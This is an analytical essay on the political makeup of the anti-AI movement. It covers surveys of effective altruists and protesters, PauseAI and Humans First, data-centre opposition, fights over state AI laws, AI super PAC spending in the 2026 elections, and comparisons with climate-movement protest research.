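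| Astral Codex Ten readers, 2025 | 5,975 | 65% Democratic | 10% Republican |
| US adult citizens, 2024 (YouGov) | 3,288 | 26% | 34% |

The surveys have similar results partly because they count some of the same people. In the LessWrong census, 28% of respondents said they were also effective altruists and another 35% said they sort of were. All the community surveys also relied on volunteers, and nobody knows how the people who didn't take part would have answered.

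### Why these are not surveys of campaigners

Most effective altruists don't campaign against AI. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* (2025) reports that, for every cause on its list, including mental health and climate change, at least half of the 2024 respondents thought it deserved significant resources. The effective altruists in AE Studio's survey considered global health and animal welfare more promising causes than AI risk, although they predicted that other effective altruists would put AI first. If 70% of effective altruists lean left, the share could still easily be different among the minority who go on marches.

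Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten represent the people who campaign against AI even less well. In the blog's survey, 43% were somewhat or extremely worried about existential risk from AI, and 35% were not very worried or not worried at all. Many of the Democrats in the survey therefore don't object to the AI companies, at least on this issue.

The alignment researchers come closest to sharing the movement's goals, as about two-thirds of them supported pausing or slowing AI development. But some worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and employees of these companies can favour a slower pace without ever joining a protest outside their offices.

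None of these surveys would reach campaigners like Jack Gardner, a 30-year-old bassist in a rock band in Boise, Idaho, who discovered that AI had made songs with copyrighted music. Mickle reports that he and his wife Cathryn, who teaches band at an elementary school, started a local branch of PauseAI, though neither had been politically active before. The branch has 10 volunteers and 500 signatures on a petition, and Cathryn Gardner says Boise's artists have been "really passionate about it". PauseAI now has 30 active local groups in the United States, up from five in 2025. If most of the new ones grow out of music scenes and schools, the EA Survey will represent PauseAI's members less well each year, though it would still be informative about the founders, early staff and donors.

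### The marches in London and San Francisco

On 28 February 2026, PauseAI and the newly founded Pull the Plug led a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Google. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimates that about 300 people were there at the peak. Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including an assembly afterwards where people discussed their fears in small groups. The march was Britain's largest AI protest so far; a PauseAI protest the previous summer had drawn a few dozen people.

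Several of the organisers had backgrounds in left-leaning causes. Frieda Lurken, who founded Pull the Plug with Harry Atkinson, also co-founded the climate group Extinction Rebellion. Pull the Plug wants citizens' assemblies with legal force to decide how AI develops, an idea that climate campaigners have often promoted. Global Action Plan, which coordinated demonstrations against data centres across Britain that weekend, supported the march. Outside Meta's offices the host asked the crowd whether they trusted the technology companies to protect their jobs, their data and their children, and the crowd shouted "no" each time. One speaker, an academic who had won a class action against Apple, talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI.

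The marchers had a wide range of worries. Many mentioned the water and energy that data centres use. A children's book illustrator had spent six hours making a flag that called AI "the thief of everything". Callum Burns-Curd, who has a master's degree in computational intelligence, told Transformer that he wasn't a Luddite and that his main fear was being turned into a paperclip, a reference to a thought experiment in which an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips converts everything else into them. These worries don't show how anyone votes, since a Conservative can worry about water and the illustrator's complaint is about property rights. But a passer-by could reasonably have taken the march for a left-wing event, as Phil Hazelden did when he went to a protest by the same two groups.

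The San Francisco march three weeks later was smaller, at about 200 people, and focused much more narrowly on extinction. The marchers wanted the heads of AI companies to say publicly that they would stop if governments could get everyone to stop. A Berkeley statistics professor spoke about the prospect of his children having no future. Another speaker wrote afterwards that most of the crowd seemed to think AI was quite likely to go rogue and kill everyone. The same speaker thought that flyers had achieved very little and that virtually everyone had come because they knew someone else who was going.

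If that is right, it could explain a lot about the makeup of AI-risk groups, even if no one feels unwelcome in them. People tend to have friends with similar politics, so a group that recruits through friends will continue to resemble its founders.

A survey of one of these marches would be cheap. Interviewers would approach, say, every second marcher and record who refused. They would ask where each person stood from left to right, using the exact wording of a national poll. They would also ask how the person voted at the last election, their postcode, what worry brought them, who told them about the march and which other causes they had marched for. Researchers could use the postcodes to compare marchers with their neighbours, and the question about who told them to test the theory about friends. If 150 of the 300 people in London had answered, the margin of error would have been about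 six points, provided that the people who refused were similar to those who agreed. That is easily precise enough to distinguish a crowd where left-leaning people outnumber right-leaning people 16 to 1 from one where the ratio is 2 to 1.

PauseAI and ControlAI could send the same questions to their mailing lists to reach supporters who never march. Learning why some people worried about AI don't join would require a survey of people outside the movement.

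### Humans First

Humans First is the best-known attempt to organise conservatives against AI. It began in early 2026 with people from both the left and the right. According to Spitfire News, which went to a Humans First meeting in March, the group had already held nine town halls that month, starting in Florida. One of its founders, Joe Allen, voted for Trump and spent five years as a correspondent for *War Room*, Steve Bannon's podcast. Its Florida director, Alice Rothbauer, was vice chairman of the Republican Party of Sarasota County. Amy Kremer, who chairs the group, was at first its director of conservative coalitions. She co-founded Women for Trump and helped to organise the rally in Washington on 6 January 2021.

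In Florida the group campaigned for Governor DeSantis's AI Bill of Rights, which would bar children from having companion chatbot accounts without a parent's consent. The state Senate passed the bill, but House Speaker Daniel Perez said the House would not vote on it. Kremer led a delegation to his office to demand that he pass it.

More than 50 people came to the New York meeting, at a church on the Upper West Side of Manhattan. Some wore merchandise supporting the city's socialist mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and Spitfire News thought the audience leaned liberal. The three organisers who spoke had all worked in left-wing organising, and one of them, Alexander McCoy, was Left Coalition Director. Allen sat in a back corner and didn't speak. The organisers asked politicians to refuse money from 11 AI companies and their big investors, and stressed that Humans First was nonpartisan. By late April,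 Mickle was describing Humans First as "a conservative anti-A.I. group" with Kremer as its chair.

Humans First openly acknowledges the help from the Center for AI Safety that Townhall treated as evidence of a left-wing plot. An organiser told Spitfire News about it and said that the group had since become independent. The center has had EA ties, according to Mickle, so an organisation from the largely left-leaning world of AI-risk advocates helped to create a group that now appeals to the right. The Republican careers of Kremer, Allen and Rothbauer are real, though. Nobody outside the group can tell whether its ordinary supporters are conservative, and we can't infer the politics of people in Sarasota from fifty people in Manhattan.

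People with EA ties also help fund work that reaches religious audiences. Michael Grayston, an evangelical pastor in Austin, Texas, became concerned after an AI companion nearly ended a friend's marriage. He held a discussion at his church with the head of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, a non-profit that accepts donations from people with EA ties. Mickle reports that Grayston has since spoken at other churches and helped write educational materials about AI for other faith leaders. "I want common-sense regulation," Grayston said. Preachers like him can recruit people whom EA forums and San Francisco marches would not reach.

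### Opponents of data centres

Bart and Amy Snyder, who farm in Wolcott, Indiana, call themselves "hard-core Republicans" and support Trump. They told Mickle they hadn't known what a data centre was until they learned that one was coming 300 yards from their home. It would use more than four million gallons of water a day, and Bart feared for the pond where he fishes. He sued to stop it and paid for a campaign to unseat three county officials who had supported it. "If you're against data centers, we'll join forces," he said of people with other politics.

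People with other politics are easy to find in these fights. Mickle also quotes Sandy Bahr, who directs the Grand Canyon chapter of the Sierra Club, an environmental group. Industry figures dismiss such critics as "doomers", a word for people who expect AI to destroy humanity. Bahr said the label was new to her. She and the Snyders oppose the same industry for overlapping reasons, and none of them got involved because of worries about superintelligence.

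A few examples of farmers don't show who belongs to more than 800 local groups, but the ABC poll gives a rough idea of who might join them. It found that 81% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans opposed a data centre in their own community. Leaving out independents, about 42% of the opponents would be Republicans in a place with equal numbers of each party, and about 63% in a county with seven Republicans for every three Democrats. This assumes that opponents in both parties are equally likely to turn up to a meeting, which nobody has checked. If this is roughly true, a group opposing a data centre will usually share the politics of its county but lean somewhat more Democratic.

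A count by party of the officials who have opposed projects would be a useful check, but it would need the same adjustment for place. On a county board with seven Republicans and no Democrats, every opponent would be a Republican. It would be better to compare how often members of each party on the same board vote against a project.

### How far the strands differ

If the indirect evidence is roughly right, the strands of the movement differ widely in their politics. Among effective altruists and alignment researchers, left-leaning people outnumber right-leaning ones by about 16 to one. Among opponents of data centres, the ratio is probably closer to even, with Republicans in the majority in many rural counties. Humans First has conservative leaders, but its membership is unknown. There are no comparable figures for the artists, unions and parents.

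The public's views can't explain much of this gap. If the parties were the same size, Republicans would make up about 38% of the people in the ABC poll who see a high risk of extinction, close to the 42% for data centres, so the two issues have similar pools of potential recruits. The difference arises later, in who hears about a group, who knows somebody in it and who decides to join. Campaigns against data centres draw in people who live nearby, including some who have never been to a protest, whereas AI-risk groups have had to find their members and began by looking among their friends.

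## Is AI becoming a party issue?

AI is becoming a party issue faster in American elections than in lawmaking. Before the November 2026 elections, many Democrats campaigned against technology companies, while President Trump promoted data centres. But bills to regulate AI still have sponsors from both parties, and some Republicans openly oppose Trump's attempts to stop states from writing their own rules.

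### How a new issue becomes partisan

Legislators can't follow the party line on a new issue until their party has one. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, a 2026 article by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff in *Policy & Internet*, describes four triggers that can create a party line.

How people define a problem with AI can make it a party issue. Suppose companies start using AI to decide whom to hire. Members of both parties may agree that applicants deserve to know how the software works. But if the complaint is that it discriminates against Black applicants, legislators are likely to follow their parties' existing positions on racial discrimination. The proposed policy can also divide the parties. Few Republicans object to making employers tell applicants about the software, but many would object to a new regulator. It also matters who takes part, because a bill that civil rights groups support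 and the chamber of commerce opposes resembles many bills the parties have fought over before.

The remaining trigger is which existing policy field politicians attach the issue to. They can treat facial recognition as a matter of policing, privacy or education, and each field has its own lobbyists, experts and party habits. Campaigners can therefore look for a field in which the parties cooperate, a tactic that Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping".

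A survey emailed to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, before there was a party line on AI, received answers from 129 offices in 44 states. Of these, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Similar shares of Democrats (76%) and Republicans (70%) considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. The parties differed on how to regulate AI, with 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans preferring formal government regulation to looser oversight. They also differed in fields that already divided them, such as policing, where 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks of using AI outweighed the benefits. For personalised recommendations, such as those on social media, the figures were closer, at 53% and 48%.

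The response rate was about 2%, and legislators who answer an unexpected email about AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues. Only about 43 of the respondents were Democrats. The gaps on policing and formal regulation are too big to be explained by chance, but a survey this small could easily miss a gap of 10 points, so the areas of agreement are less certain.

### A bail law in Idaho

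A 2019 Idaho bill shows how legislators can avoid the triggers. Some American courts use software to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Representative Chaney, a Republican, introduced the bill, which would have required proof that these tools were free of bias. His supporters told a House committee that the software could let racial bias into the courts. Representative Hartgen denied that the bias they described existed. A lawyer for the state's criminal defence attorneys argued that the existing bail system already discriminated by wealth, and that the problem with algorithms was only theoretical.

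Chaney then changed his argument, saying the main concern was that nobody could know how much weight the software gave each factor. After the bill narrowly got out of committee, legislators removed the requirement to prove fairness but kept a requirement that the public could inspect the documents behind the tools, with no exception for trade secrets. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union also told legislators about a lawsuit over algorithms that Idaho had used in decisions on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. That made the bill seem less about crime and more about how the state uses computers. The Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously.

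Jeff Clayton, who ran a trade association of bail insurance companies, was central to drafting and amending the bill. These companies lose business when courts release people without bail, which the software makes easier. Republicans who might have resisted a new regulation as bad for business therefore heard a business argument for this one.

In 2021, Colorado's legislators voted along party lines on a bill about AI in insurance pricing. Supporters defined the problem as discrimination. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice organisations testified for the bill, while ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed it or asked for radical changes. No academics testified. A year later, Republicans split over a Colorado bill to restrict facial recognition in police forces and schools. Six academics supported that bill, and the police chiefs' association favoured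 a pause.

Jacobson and colleagues think the parties later had less room to agree because politicians increasingly dealt with AI in fields where the parties already had positions, and because AI developers learned to lobby. Legislators also moved from mild measures to stronger ones. In 2019, both parties in Illinois supported requiring employers to get applicants' consent before using AI to review video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans voted against requiring employers to report the race of the people they rejected and hired. The earlier agreement may have been shallow, since Democrats could accept a weak rule as a first step while Republicans accepted it to prevent a stronger one.

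This account is plausible, but it rests on four cases from 2019 to 2022, all of which ended in laws. The researchers didn't study any bills that party conflict may have killed, so their cases probably make cooperation look easier than it was.

Republican and Democratic local officials seemed to be moving closer together on AI regulation at about the same time. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, narrowing the party gap from 32 points to 16.

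Democratic and Republican officials in the survey had similar expectations of what AI would do. They differed more over remedies. Democrats were more supportive of nearly every policy, including higher corporate taxes, stronger antitrust rules and a stronger safety net. Democrats generally favour those policies anyway, so this looks more like the policy-tools trigger than a disagreement about AI. The survey also carried little political risk, since 57% of the officials thought they were unlikely to make any decisions about AI in the next few years, and a Republican could support regulation without annoying a donor or a president. By 2026, however, many county boards were voting on data centres.

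### The fight over state laws

Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, so states have passed AI laws of their own. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites an industry count of 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Technology companies would prefer a single national standard that overrides state laws (federal preemption).

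On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Senators of both parties evidently disliked the moratorium, but the vote shows little about how strict they want AI rules to be, because a senator can defend a state's right to regulate and still think most of its regulations are foolish. Preempting state laws divides Republicans because it is meant to reduce regulation of companies but takes power from the states, many of which Republicans govern.

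In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, Trump tried to do part of what the Senate had refused to pass into law. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he cut off some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous". In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that in July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed treating some state AI laws as already overridden where they conflict with federal rules.

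ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states had kept legislating. Connecticut's Democratic governor signed a broad AI law that the industry had asked him to veto. Colorado's governor, also a Democrat, signed a weaker replacement for his state's 2024 AI law while Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original. The two governors belonged to the same party but were not equally willing to confront the industry.

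Some Republicans resist preemption too. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, arguing that states should keep control over children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, and leave catastrophic risks to the federal government. A proposal in Congress would block state rules for three years, which Fiefia called "a lifetime in AI." His bill would make AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents. He withdrew it earlier in 2026 but plans to bring it back.

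Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sponsor the main House bill on advanced AI. It covers only developers of very large models, and its first version barred states from imposing certain new duties on them. After the Democrats won the House, Trahan released an outline that would let stricter state laws stand. The parties may well end up arguing over the bill's limit on states, but both sponsors started out wanting a federal law.

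The White House has also reached a voluntary accord with AI companies. A Republican can support it without accepting any new regulation. Jacobson and colleagues found that soft measures often won votes from both parties in the states. But a Democrat who suspects the accord is a substitute for legislation has good reason to reject it.

### Trump's case for AI and the Republicans who don't make it

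The Trump administration presents AI mainly as an opportunity and a race with China. Vice President Vance told an international summit in Paris in 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In September 2026 Trump applied the same thinking to data centres. Rim Country Gazette's *AI Companies Dump $265 Million Into Midterms to promote Data Centers* (2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that communities should reject them only if they want to be "backwards and poor", and ended with "let Data Reign". He has also called data centres a "Golden Goose" and accused their critics of being in China's pocket.

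These are strong party cues. A Republican who believes them has to see a neighbour's complaint about a data centre as a threat to national prosperity, or even as help for a foreign rival. Yet many Republican candidates presented data centres themselves as the problem. NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) analysed campaign advertisements that mentioned data centres between January and August. Over $22 million was spent on advertisements supporting Republican candidates and over $21 million on those supporting Democrats. Most of the advertisements from both sides complained that data centres get too many tax breaks and raise electricity bills. A committee supporting Byron Donalds, the Republican candidate for governor of Florida, paid more than $2.5 million for an advertisement that promised to protect families from data centres that "jack up utility rates". A Republican operative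 told NPR anonymously that the party was not commenting publicly on data centres because its members disagreed.

Electricity bills are a convenient issue for opponents of data centres because nobody in either party campaigns for higher ones. The political scientist Michael Franz told NPR that a Democrat can add an argument about the environment and a Republican can add one about big corporations. The parties have also cooperated on the issue in Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that on 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill, with the Republican Shelley Moore Capito among its sponsors, that would protect households from some of the costs of data centres' energy use and change the federal rules on building permits.

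Religious and family organisations give conservatives other reasons to dissent. In *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025), Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies said that Trump's AI policy was unpopular because the president's main adviser on it represented Big Tech. He wanted Trump to listen to religious Americans, workers and campaigners for child safety. Toscano is trying to have AI treated as a family issue instead of a technology and trade issue, which would take it out of an area where the companies have influence.

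### Money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs, political committees that can raise unlimited sums, fought over AI regulation in 2026, both with money from AI companies and their investors. Leading the Future wants light federal rules that override state laws. It had received about $126 million by 29 October, according to Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election* (2026), including $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. Public First wants stricter rules. Its non-profit arm raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

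Leading the Future and Public First each have one committee that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans, and neither network belongs to a party. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Leading the Future gave $10 million to each of its two committees in the same quarter. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, lead Public First.

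The totals and results in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), a syndicated Bloomberg article. The party breakdown comes from Citation Needed, an online tracker of political spending, and covers spending only up to early July.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total spent on the 2026 elections | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
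| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48 (two races undecided) | 10 of 17 |
| Spent for Democrats, to early July | $7.2 million | $15.6 million |
| Spent for Republicans, to early July | $9.3 million | $4.7 million |
| Spent against Democrats, to early July | $8 million | none |
| Spent against Republicans, to early July | none | about $0.1 million |

A single race largely explains why Public First looks like a Democratic group in these figures and Leading the Future looks hostile to Democrats. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Fortune (2026) reported at the time that it was the only contest in which both sides had fought. Bores lost to another Democrat. Without that race, both networks' spending up to early July would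 probably have leaned Republican. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports that in July Public First announced $15 million for a dozen Republican members of Congress.

The win rates don't show which network was more persuasive, because Leading the Future mostly supported candidates in safe seats. During the primaries, Irwin noted in *What the first AI elections tell us* that the network was "claiming sure-fire winners as its own", while Public First spent where it might change the result. HR NEWS (2026), in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, cites an analysis by The Intercept finding that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending went to contested races in the general election.

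The industry's side did badly when it took risks. Leading the Future and a closely linked committee spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning*). Graham lost, although Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024. Two Republican candidates for the House, in North Carolina and Montana, also lost after each getting more than $500,000 (Daily Caller News Foundation, *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*). But several Republicans backed by Public First lost too (UA.News, *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*), and the Democrats it backed did better. Democrats were winning almost everywhere that year, so a candidate's party probably mattered more than which AI network had paid for the advertisements.

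Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Democrats took the House by at least 259 seats to 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44. Many of the winners had campaigned against the AI industry. Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas both used voters' unease about data centres to defeat Republican incumbents. William Lawrence, a new Democratic congressman from Michigan, had called for a pause on AI development. Democrats could also point to the Republicans' donors. Miller and colleagues report that Musk spent about $224 million on Republicans in Texas, and that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million and the Brockmans $50 million, both mainly to Republicans. Some of this money overlaps with Leading the Future's, and Musk had many reasons to spend besides AI. Even so, a voter who saw these names would have had good reason to think the industry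 had chosen a party.

More than half of voters told exit pollsters that AI and data centres had been a major factor in their choice. But people are not very good at explaining their own votes, and someone who already planned to vote Democratic could also dislike data centres without that changing their vote. A better test would be whether Democrats gained more in districts with a planned data centre than in similar districts without one.

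Donalds's victory in Florida doesn't fit well with the view that voters simply punished Republicans over AI. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting him. Public First also ran advertisements for him, because he appeared to oppose federal preemption, and he ended up supporting state regulation. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the Democrats who benefited most from Leading the Future's support, likewise called for "federal guardrails" and warned that AI could "destroy our kids".

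Democrats have a reason in the new Congress not to make AI entirely their own issue. A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election. Even if all 56 Democrats supported a strict AI law, they would need four Republicans, and Trump could still veto it. But Democrats can hold hearings without Republican help, and Senator Ed Markey has promised so many subpoenas that technology bosses will "need to plant new forests" for the paper. Such hearings would put AI on the news as a fight between Democrats and Trump's donors, even if no bill passes.

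### Why the opposition looks left-wing

Most Republicans oppose a new data centre in their community, yet people often assume that opposition to AI is a left-wing cause. In *Many anti-AI arguments are conservative arguments*, Goedecke, a blogger who places himself on the left, attributes this mostly to bad timing. He argues that many technology executives moved to the right in 2024, just as the public was getting used to ChatGPT. The billionaires promising that AI would change the world were the same people who had just backed Trump. Trump then promoted AI himself and posted AI-generated pictures, which gave people who disliked him another reason to dislike AI.

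The other explanation is that the left distrusted large companies long before some of them started building AI. In *Data center backlash is panicking tech oligarchs ahead of midterms*, Marcotte (2026) attacks data centres as a symbol of "vampiric capitalism" and hopes that their opponents will go on to restrict cryptocurrency and online betting. This argument doesn't depend on anything specific to AI. Weigel calls this kind of anti-billionaire politics "second nature" to most Democrats.

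The timing of the evidence suggests that Democrats want AI regulated more because of an older distrust of companies than as a reaction to Trump's second term. When Jacobson and colleagues asked state legislators in late 2021 whom they should listen to about AI, Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did. In spring 2022, local Democratic officials were already 32 points more favourable to regulation than Republican ones. Both surveys came before ChatGPT and well before Trump returned to office. The share of Democrats worried about AI also rose between 2021 and 2023, when Joe Biden was president.

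Trump probably matters more for what happened next. Pew found that concern about AI fell among Republicans between 2023 and 2025, as one would expect if some of them were following their leaders. The gap between the parties' opinions of OpenAI also widened after 2024. Even so, Trump can't fully explain why the movement looked left-wing in Britain. The left-leaning organisers of the London march in February 2026 may have disliked him, but they were protesting in a country with a Labour government.

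Goedecke finds left-wing opposition to AI odd because many arguments against AI are conservative in form. He says the left was largely hostile to copyright before 2023 but now accuses AI companies of stealing copyrighted work. The claim that machine-made art damages the human spirit resembles the appeals to intuition that conservatives make against abortion. Conservatives have usually been the ones to dismiss strange new art as inhuman. Stopping a new technology to save jobs is also conservative in the literal sense, and the left showed little sympathy for coal miners who were losing theirs.

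Goedecke's examples are less inconsistent than he suggests. As he acknowledges, many people on the left disliked copyright partly because it enriched large media companies. If they objected mainly to large companies taking advantage of everyone else, they could consistently oppose both a film studio that sues its fans and an AI company that copies an illustrator's work. Coal is a harder case, but the left opposed coal because of the climate, and mining coal leads to emissions that illustration doesn't. Goedecke later accepted his readers' point that automation weakens labour, so a left that cares mainly about workers will naturally oppose AI.

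Distrust of companies doesn't explain the argument about the human spirit. Someone who believes art should come from people would object just as much to a free image generator built by a charity. Conservatives can make that argument without borrowing from the left. Goedecke expects anti-AI rhetoric to become less left-wing, and he wonders whether some people on the left will warm to AI once the right starts attacking it.

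## How does the anti-AI movement compare with the environmental movement?

Climate marchers lean left at least as heavily as the communities that many AI-risk advocates come from. The two causes differ more in public opinion, where Democrats and Republicans are much further apart on climate change than on AI. The parties once agreed more on the environment, and the main American environmental laws passed with votes from both. Researchers disagree about why that agreement ended, and their explanations lead to different forecasts for AI.

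### How to survey a crowd

Nobody has a list of the people on a march, so researchers can't draw names from one as pollsters do. Interviewers who choose for themselves tend to go to whoever looks approachable. *Protest for a future*, by Wahlström, Kocyba and colleagues, describes how their survey teams avoided this. On 15 March 2019, they surveyed strikes in 13 European cities by Fridays for Future, the school-strike movement that Greta Thunberg started. A team member called a pointer counted the rows of marchers, skipped a fixed number, and picked one person from the next row for an interviewer to approach, alternating between the left, middle and right. In a standing crowd, pointers worked inwards from the edge and left a longer gap after each person, because the rings of a round crowd contain fewer people towards the centre.

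The survey teams gave each person they picked a flyer with a link to an online questionnaire. They approached more than 10,000 people and received 1,905 responses, with response rates ranging from 12% in Amsterdam to 30% in Stockholm. To find out who was ignoring the flyers, interviewers also asked every fifth person a few questions on the spot. In Stockholm, 76% of the people who answered only on the spot were under 20, compared with 54% of those who filled in the questionnaire, so the online results make the Stockholm march look older than it was.

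Dana Fisher, an American sociologist who has surveyed protests for about two decades, uses a simpler method. Good Authority's *The young climate strikers marching this week are all fired up* describes how her team of 13 walked through the crowd at a climate strike in Washington in September 2019 and approached every fifth person. It is harder to refuse someone in person than to forget a flyer, and 79% of those approached took part, giving her 193 responses.

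### Who marches for the climate

Most of the people in Fisher's Washington survey placed themselves on the left. About 24% chose "very left" and 9% called themselves moderate. When she asked whom they would vote for in the 2020 presidential election, 41% named Elizabeth Warren, 20% Bernie Sanders and 12% Joe Biden. With 193 respondents, the "very left" figure has a margin of error of about six points.

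Fisher also surveyed the hosts of the 633 strikes around the country. According to Maryland Today, the Washington marchers were significantly less left-leaning than those hosts. If AI-risk groups follow the same pattern, their marchers will be less left-wing than surveys of the communities their founders came from suggest.

Many American climate marchers came to the movement through the wider opposition to Trump. Fisher's surveys of marches in Washington after the 2016 election found that participants had overwhelmingly voted for Hillary Clinton, according to Climate Advocacy Lab's *A scientist who studies protest says 'the resistance' isn't slowing down*. Fisher (2019), in *Survey*, reports that a quarter of young American climate activists had first protested at a large march against the Trump administration. Of the 220 students she surveyed in the United States, 44% had also joined the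 March for Our Lives, a protest against gun violence. People who join this way have usually already chosen a political side. Trump's support for data centres could lead the same people to protest against AI.

In Britain, Extinction Rebellion tried much harder to look nonpartisan. The group, which used mass arrests to demand faster action on climate change, claimed to be "beyond politics". Before the 2019 general election, its activists glued themselves to the campaign buses of Labour, the Liberal Democrats and the Conservatives. Roger Hallam, a co-founder, wanted the movement to appeal to the right as well as the left.

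Few people at Extinction Rebellion's London protests in April and October 2019 supported the Conservatives. *A New Climate Movement?* (Saunders, Doherty and Hayes, 2020) reports on 232 completed questionnaires from those protests. The Green Party was the closest match for 59.1% of respondents, Labour for 15.5% and the Liberal Democrats for 3.9%. One person felt closest to the Conservatives. Only 1.1% had voted Conservative in 2017, when the party won about 42% of the national vote.

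About 15% of the people who took a flyer replied, so some Conservatives may have been there and not answered. People who filled in the questionnaire differed significantly only in age from those who only spoke to an interviewer, but the listed comparisons don't include party. If Conservatives had been one-fifth as likely as everyone else to reply, they would still have made up less than 3% of the protesters. Effective altruists are less lopsided than the protesters, with about one right-leaning person for every 16 left-leaning ones. Party loyalty and self-placement are different measures, but AI-risk advocates don't seem unusually left-wing for a protest movement.

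Extinction Rebellion recruited new protesters. Nearly three-quarters of the April respondents remembered attending ten or fewer demonstrations. But 85% had a degree, more than twice the national average, and about two-thirds called themselves middle class. PauseAI's new American branches may likewise attract first-time protesters without making the group more conservative.

Friendship explains less about who joins Extinction Rebellion than it may about who joins AI-risk groups. About a fifth of Extinction Rebellion's protesters came alone, and only 19% said that someone had specifically asked them to take part. Some defendants first met when the police arrested them. Friends, fellow members and social media spread the news, but Saunders and colleagues think the group mainly attracted people who already believed in the cause and were frustrated with ordinary politics. If so, a movement can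 become politically one-sided even when few of its members bring their friends.

School strikers relied more on each other for recruitment. Wahlström and colleagues found that a third of the school students had received a personal invitation, usually from a friend, and that 72% had invited someone else. The strikes were also far larger than any AI protest. *Protest for a future II*, by de Moor, Uba and colleagues, puts worldwide attendance in September 2019 at 7.6 million, including 250,000 in New York. The largest AI marches in London and San Francisco had a few hundred people each.

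The September organisers explicitly invited adults, and the crowds were older than in March. Almost a third of the marchers were 19 or under, compared with 45% aged 14 to 19 in March. The two surveys covered different cities, so the whole change can't be credited to the invitation, but the change suggests that organisers have some influence over who comes. They can also influence how a march looks. In Warsaw they asked people not to bring party symbols. In Manchester, left-wing groups were much less visible than at most British protests, and the slogans were mainly moral.

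A vague demand helps hold together a crowd of people with different politics. Fridays for Future mostly told politicians to listen to scientists. In *Climate change or what?*, Svensson and Wahlström (2021) read strikers' answers from seven European cities about what should be done. The most common answer was top-down action within the existing system, but many strikers wanted individuals to change how they live. Those furthest to the left were more likely than others to want ordinary people to change the system itself. PauseAI asks for an international treaty, a more specific demand that leaves less room for people with different ideas about the economy to march together without noticing that they disagree.

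A right-wing government can act on a cause whose activists almost never vote for it, as Britain's Conservative government did on climate change. Michael Gove, the environment minister, praised the school strikes, although Prime Minister Theresa May complained about wasted lesson time. In June 2019, between Extinction Rebellion's two London protests, May's government wrote into law a target of net zero emissions by 2050. The protests may have had little to do with that decision.

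All these surveys took place at marches and blockades. The closest equivalent to those protesters in the anti-AI movement is PauseAI. A farmer fighting a data centre has more in common with somebody fighting a landfill site or a pipeline.

### How Americans sorted on the environment

In the early 1970s, both American parties supported environmental laws. President Nixon, a Republican, created the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970 and signed that year's Clean Air Act, which had passed the Senate 73 to 0. When he vetoed the Clean Water Act in 1972, Congress overrode the veto, 52 to 12 in the Senate.

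Voters in the two parties still agreed about global warming in the 1990s. In a 1997 Gallup poll, about half of Democrats and half of Republicans said that its effects had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats and four in ten Republicans said so. In 2021, the figures were 82% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans, a gap of 53 points. Democrats' views changed more than Republicans' between 1997 and 2021.

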